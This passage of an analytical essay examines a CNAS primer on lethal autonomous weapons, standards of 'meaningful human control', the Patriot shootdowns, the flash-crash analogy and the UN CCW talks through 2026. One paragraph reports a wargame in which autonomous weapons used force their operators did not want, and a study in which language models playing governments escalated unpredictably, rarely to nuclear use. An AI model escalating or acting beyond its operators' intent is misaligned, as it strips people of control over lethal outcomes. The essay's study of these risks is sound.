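Next they ask what the standard is for, and find three concerns in the writing of its supporters:

- **Accountability.** A weapon might hit the wrong target without anyone being responsible, because no human chose that target.
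- **Moral responsibility.** Machines are not moral agents, so people should make the moral judgements, such as how many civilian deaths an attack could justify.
- **Controllability.** A weapon might be lawful when it works but do enormous harm when it malfunctions.

They then look at how people control weapons already. A soldier entering a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian. A pilot attacking a distant aircraft relies entirely on sensors and computers. In a planned air strike, lawyers and commanders may have chosen the target long before the pilot takes off. The crew of an automated missile defence sets its rules, switches it on and watches. Horowitz and Scharre judge that humans have meaningful control in all these cases, and ask what the cases have in common. Their answer is the list that the primer reproduces:

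1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons.
2. They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Proper design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon.

Like the February paper's definition of autonomy, this method starts from existing weapons, so the standard can't be used to show that armies lack control over the way they already use them. The wording also refers to decisions about using weapons, not about attacking particular targets. Campaigners had meant the phrase as a barrier to autonomous weapons, but a commander who understood a loitering munition well and sent it to search an empty stretch of desert could satisfy all three components.

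### Rival standards and the catapult

The March paper compares two earlier proposals, one from Article 36 and a stricter one from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics.

| | Article 36, 2013 | ICRAC, 2014 | Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Adequate information on the target area, the reason for suggesting a target, the mission and the weapon's effects | "Full" awareness of the target area and the ability to react to changes | Enough to ensure that the action is lawful |
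| Decision | A positive human action starts the attack | Active thought, with enough time to deliberate | An informed, conscious decision |
| Stopping an attack | No requirement | A means of stopping it rapidly | No requirement |
| Accountability | Those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome | Not listed | Should follow from informed decisions |
| Design and training | Not listed | Not listed | Required |

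Horowitz and Scharre prefer Article 36's standard of "adequate" knowledge of the target area to ICRAC's "full" knowledge. They point out that people have attacked without perfect knowledge since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a rock after throwing it, so ICRAC's standard would arguably outlaw the sling.

This argument works against ICRAC's wording, which applies to every weapon, but less well against the idea behind it. A catapult's stone lands within seconds, roughly where someone aimed it, without searching for a target. A Harpy can search for more than two hours, during which a school bus may arrive or the war may end. The longer a weapon searches and the more targets it could attack, the more useful the ability to call it off. ICRAC could have avoided most of the ridicule by limiting its requirement to weapons that search for their own targets.

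Article 36 also wanted human control over each individual attack, though one attack could include several targets. Horowitz and Scharre don't settle whether control belongs at that level, with the commander who writes the rules of engagement, or partly with the weapon's designers. They also leave open whether meaningful human control is a new legal principle or just a way of complying with existing ones, and whether it is the right concept at all. They describe the paper as a step in a continuing discussion, "not intended as a final answer".

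The primer includes none of this. Its box on the subject lists "three essential components" without qualification. The March paper also uses that phrase, but with pages of doubts around it. A delegate who read only the box could easily have mistaken one side's proposal for an agreed definition.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early in the Iraq War, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing the airmen aboard. The British military inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an incoming anti-radar missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and had been trained to trust the system.

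The first component requires an informed, conscious decision. The crew made a decision, and they had more information than a blinking light would give, but the most important piece of it was wrong.

Under the second, strangely, a crew could have enough information to act lawfully but not enough to avoid killing their own side. "Given what they know" could mean what the crew's screen showed, and shooting at an incoming missile is lawful. Even with hindsight, killing an ally by mistake isn't generally a breach of IHL.

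The failure falls under the third component, because the inquiry criticised the crew's training and found the criteria for classifying missiles too broad. On this reading, humans lacked meaningful control because of choices that designers and trainers had made well before the war. That doesn't mean anyone would be held accountable for those deaths, because so many people share the responsibility.

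The engagement would not have met ICRAC's standard, because the crew lacked both full awareness and time to deliberate. But the standard would also have ruled out firing at a real missile with a minute to spare, which is the kind of engagement the Patriot was built for.

Horowitz and Scharre mention the shootdowns only in a footnote, as a real example of the accountability gap. A few pages later, they count human-supervised defensive systems, which include the Patriot, among the weapons over which humans have "effective control", and use them to derive the standard. Perhaps the crews usually have control and lost it in 2003. If so, control depends on how a particular battery is working on a given day, and one can't use a list of components to certify a whole class of weapons.

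### Human control in the UN texts

In November 2019, CCW members endorsed eleven guiding principles, which do not include the phrase "meaningful human control". One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Another is that human-machine interaction, which may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure that the weapon's use complies with international law.

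Later drafts were stricter. The November 2024 version would have prohibited autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In the next round of drafting, the chair moved this requirement from the section on existing IHL to the section on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The move suggested that requiring human control does more than restate existing rules, a question the March paper had left open.

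The final negotiations went in the opposite direction. In August 2026, the ICRC was still commenting on a requirement for "human judgement and control", with four specific measures to implement it. By the last day of the talks, the phrase was "control and human judgment", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. In that order, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Three days earlier, Human Rights Watch's statement to the *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had praised the draft's structure and its emphasis on the role of humans in the use of force.

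South Korea's Hankyoreh 21 (2026) reported in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (the title asks whether AI weapons with a lower bar for human control will bring disaster) that wording on human control had been removed from the text. That is an overstatement, because the chair still listed a requirement of control and human judgement when presenting the adopted report at the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and said that the text specifies how people exercise it. But Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

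States also disagree about what the remaining words require. Turkey stated for the record that the words set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control. It added that a weapon may perform autonomous functions within limits a human authorised beforehand. Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to decide what form it takes. According to a United Nations transcript of the debate on the clause, another delegation wanted to keep the concept of human control because courts would otherwise struggle to establish who was responsible for a war crime.

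The technology may make that harder. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the blog EJIL: Talk!, describes networks in which one sensor finds a possible target, a separate system checks it and a weapon elsewhere attacks, with the roles changing as circumstances do. A requirement that "the operator" exercise judgement is fairly clear for a crew beside a Patriot battery, but in such a network it may be unclear who the operator is.

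## The stability argument and what the UN talks did next

On the primer's last page, Scharre and colleagues turn from how autonomous weapons would behave in a war to whether they could start one. They give the argument in a few bullet points, and Scharre supplied several missing steps when he spoke in Geneva on 13 April. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. States have reasons to acquire the weapons. Scharre listed three in CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). Machines react faster than people, they can keep working when an enemy jams the link to an unmanned vehicle, and each country may fear that others will get them first.
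2. Rival systems then meet for the first time in a real confrontation. Countries are unlikely to share their algorithms, so nobody can test the combination beforehand.
3. One machine misreads something, another reacts, and the shooting spreads before people can step in. Scharre called the result a "flash war".

Scharre thought jamming was a limited reason to want autonomous weapons. A drone with no link can still carry out surveillance or strike fixed targets that a person approved earlier, and a person could approve new targets over a connection as slow as a 1990s dial-up modem. The remaining reasons to want autonomy are hunting moving targets with no link at all, and self-defence.

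He also expected autonomous weapons to appear first undersea, in the air, in space or in cyberspace, where there are few civilians and the weapons are easier to use lawfully. But he warned that those undersea, in space or in cyberspace could be quite troubling for stability. A machine that hunts submarines, for example, could sink one carrying nuclear missiles. Rules designed only to protect civilians could therefore permit some of the weapons most likely to cause a crisis. This is probably the best reason for the separate study of stability that the primer recommends.

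Scharre and colleagues also argue that automated air and missile defences could improve stability by making an attack less likely to succeed, and so less tempting. The argument is strongest for defences around bases and ships, which reduce what an attacker gains by striking first, and weaker for defences that cover a whole country. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such defences by treaty in 1972, partly because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to attack.

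The argument is weakest in explaining how an exchange of fire becomes a war, because leaders still have to decide what to do next. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Governments may find it easier to back down when machines destroy only other machines, a possibility missing from the primer.

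Experimental evidence is limited. For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran a wargame about a crisis in East Asia. Weapons that the players had set to autonomous mode used force in a situation the players had not foreseen and where they did not want force used. This is close to what the primer describes, but a single game can't show how often it would happen.

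In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models each run simulations of eight rival countries over 14 turns. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. But those models are now several generations old, and they were acting as governments rather than controlling weapons.

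### The flash crash of 2010

The primer cites the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as evidence of the danger of interacting machines. According to Scharre and colleagues, an automated trade and high-frequency trading algorithms together caused the crash, in which the American stock market "lost nearly 10% of its value in a very short period of time".

The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

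High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and then began selling them to each other. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their holdings grew by only about 200. This raised the trading volume, and the selling program responded by selling faster.

At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back and the price of the futures began to recover. Many individual shares kept trading at strange prices for some minutes, and a few sold for a cent.

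The primer's "nearly 10%" is misleading because it is roughly the whole day's fall at its worst point. The main indices were already down over 4% from the previous day when the sudden plunge began, and they then lost another 5 to 6% within minutes. In Geneva, Scharre said that the market had lost nearly 10% "in just a few minutes", which is almost double the sudden plunge that the analogy is about.

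A smaller number doesn't weaken the analogy much, since the analogy rests on the mechanism. The selling program did what its users had told it to do, and as far as anyone knows, so did most of the others, but their combined effect caused the trouble.

On 21 April 2015, just after the meeting, American prosecutors announced charges against Navinder Sarao, a London trader, for contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such deceptive orders, though economists disagree about how much he affected prices on the day of the crash. Scharre had warned in his talk that an enemy could trick an autonomous weapon with false data, and Sarao had apparently done the equivalent to trading algorithms.

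### Who could halt a war?

Scharre and colleagues note that the crash led to new "circuit breakers" for shares. They suggest that states consider "human circuit breakers" for autonomous weapons, but don't explain how these would work.

The circuit breaker that helped in 2010 was software that triggered a five-second pause. A person watching the screen would have struggled to understand the situation in that time, let alone respond. A person could more realistically decide whether weapons may resume firing after an automatic stop.

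The exchange could also stop everyone at once, because all trading in those contracts went through it, but no one has that power over two armies. A government can halt its own weapons, but the enemy's may keep firing, and a five-second pause could be fatal for a missile defence system. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of the most absurd trades afterwards, but no one can undo the sinking of a ship.

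A breaker on only one side could still help. Suppose that each shot from either side draws an average of 1.5 shots in reply. Every round of reply and counter-reply then multiplies the firing by 2.25. If one side limits its weapons to an average of half a shot in reply, the multiplier drops to 0.75 and the exchange dies out, even if the other side changes nothing. But the restrained side takes more fire than it returns, and its commanders would be tempted to switch off the limit during the kind of crisis it was meant for.

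Agreement between rivals would reduce that temptation. Scharre told the delegates that countries needed to discuss "rules of the road" for autonomy in weapons. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), he and Horowitz proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies to avoid dangerous encounters at sea. Such an agreement can work between two or three rivals without over a hundred governments taking part.

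### A recommendation without a sponsor

CNAS had several chances to promote a working group on stability. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* lists Scharre and Horowitz as invited speakers, as well as separate CNAS contributions on Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

Delegates raised the subject too. The most detailed record of the week is *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015), by the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It describes China's concern that autonomous weapons would upset the strategic balance and that developing countries would be the victims. Britain asked whether the weapons would encourage arms races, and Pakistan thought they would make war more likely.

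Horowitz spoke on Thursday afternoon, in a session on "general security issues". Nine states took part in the discussion, mostly by asking questions. Iraq asked how to keep the weapons away from terrorists, since Islamic State had already bought armed drones on the black market, and Greece asked whether anyone could trace an attack to its source. Horowitz had also presented a survey of public opinion, and Russia, Sierra Leone and the academics' group ICRAC used part of their time to respond to it.

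On Friday, ten days after CNAS published the primer, states discussed what to do next. CNAS had by then stopped pressing the primer's main proposal, at least in public. Its *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on Way Ahead* (2015) mentions neither stability nor a working group. It deals with the lack of a common language, the apparent agreement that human judgement is necessary, and the danger of "rushing to judgment" about future technology.

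According to Wareham's summaries, none of the 28 states that spoke about the way ahead asked for a group on stability. At least a dozen wanted a formal group of governmental experts. Others favoured work on transparency, human control or national legal reviews of new weapons. Wareham was campaigning for a ban and may have left out things that interested her less, though she recorded many remarks about security earlier in the week.

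UN Geneva's closing press release, *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015), lists "general security" among the topics examined but mentions no follow-up on it. That November the member states simply scheduled a third informal meeting for April 2016, as Reaching Critical Will reported.

The chair, Michael Biontino, then recommended a formal expert group. According to Reaching Critical Will, the group's proposed topics included the risk of an arms race, along with definitions, human rights, cyber-operations, legality and accountability. The review conference set up the group in December 2016. Digital Watch's history of the talks lists military implications and "international security challenges" on the group's agenda, but no separate group on stability.

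The CCW was an awkward place to make a proposal based on stability. The mandate tied discussion to the treaty's "objectives and purposes", which are humanitarian, and the risk that an autonomous submarine hunter might start a nuclear war doesn't fit easily within them. Russia and the United States would also have had to discuss their military plans in front of the other countries.

### From principles to "elaborate"

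The expert group first met in November 2017. In 2019 the member states endorsed its eleven guiding principles, but they disagreed about what to do with them. Some states wanted a treaty, some a political declaration and some further discussion of existing law, while others thought no new measures were necessary. The group could not agree on a substantive report for its 2020 session or on conclusions in 2021.

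In 2023, states gave the group a more specific task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This led to a draft known as the rolling text, which the chair revised after each round. Even the December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included a warning that no part had consensus until the whole text did. Digital Watch's outline of an earlier version lists definitions, IHL, human control, prohibitions, precautions and accountability, but not escalation between rival states.

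Support for using the draft as the basis for a treaty grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on it, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70, of which 66 were parties to the CCW. The 66 made up just over half of the CCW's 128 parties, which wasn't enough under its consensus rule.

Before the review conference of November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set the end of that year as a deadline for starting them. *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that about 100 states supported binding rules, while Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them.

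The fullest account of the final days is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but his sequence of drafts is specific:

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
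| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia had blocked the agenda on the opening Monday. On the last night it reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text over several days, but the objections he describes from the final hours are all Russian.

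The verb in the CCW's mandate may matter less than it seemed at the time. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which led to a binding treaty in 2024. But that mandate specified a convention, whereas the CCW's specifies only "an instrument", to be ready by 2028, and leaves open whether any of it will be legally binding.

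Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while admitting that one could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions seem defensible, because the talks will continue with a deadline, but every government that opposed a treaty in November can still block one in 2028.

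### Tracing the primer's influence

There is little sign that the primer changed any of this. The drone research centre at Bard College republished it as *CNAS Primer on LAWS for UN Delegates* (2015), so it circulated beyond CNAS's website. But Wareham's summaries of the delegations' statements don't mention it, and delegations did not adopt its one procedural recommendation. Delegates may still have found it useful without citing it, as people do with most briefings.

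Similar wording is weak evidence of the primer's influence, because its main ideas all had earlier sources. The CCW draft's exception for a "specific target or group of targets" resembles the primer's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, but the Pentagon's 2012 directive already referred to "specific target groups". In *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW*, Boulanin (2016) found parallels to Norway's and Austria's 2014 descriptions in the work of Christof Heyns and the roboticist Noel Sharkey, and compared these with the directive. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the NGO Article 36.

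ICRAC also made the stability argument. It gave the same delegates a memorandum on security, *LAWS* (2015), which lists ten problems. During the session on law, the group warned about unexpected interactions between complex systems and about attacks too fast for people to stop. Asaro's *ICRAC second statement on Overarching Issues, 2015 CCW Expert Meeting* (2015) added that autonomous weapons would increase the risk of pre-emptive attacks, including nuclear ones. ICRAC saw this as a reason for a ban, while CNAS saw it as a reason for more study.

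Scharre and Sayler's ideas are more likely to have spread through their later work than through the four-page primer. Scharre and Sayler attended the 2016 meeting, and Scharre addressed the formal expert group in 2017. He developed the idea of a flash war in his book *Army of None* (2018). Sayler moved to the Congressional Research Service, where she has written briefings for Congress on American policy towards autonomous weapons and on the UN talks.

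Horowitz had the most direct access to policy. In a 2021 talk, *An Overview of Autonomy in Weapon Systems and International Negotiations*, he described confidence-building measures and standard setting as promising. He was running the Pentagon's emerging capabilities office when the department updated its directive in January 2023. The next month, the United States launched a non-binding declaration on military AI, which more than fifty states have since endorsed. Under one of its measures, states should be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. This is close to a human circuit breaker, but the 2012 directive had already required safeguards against unintended engagements, so even this idea may have come from the Pentagon.
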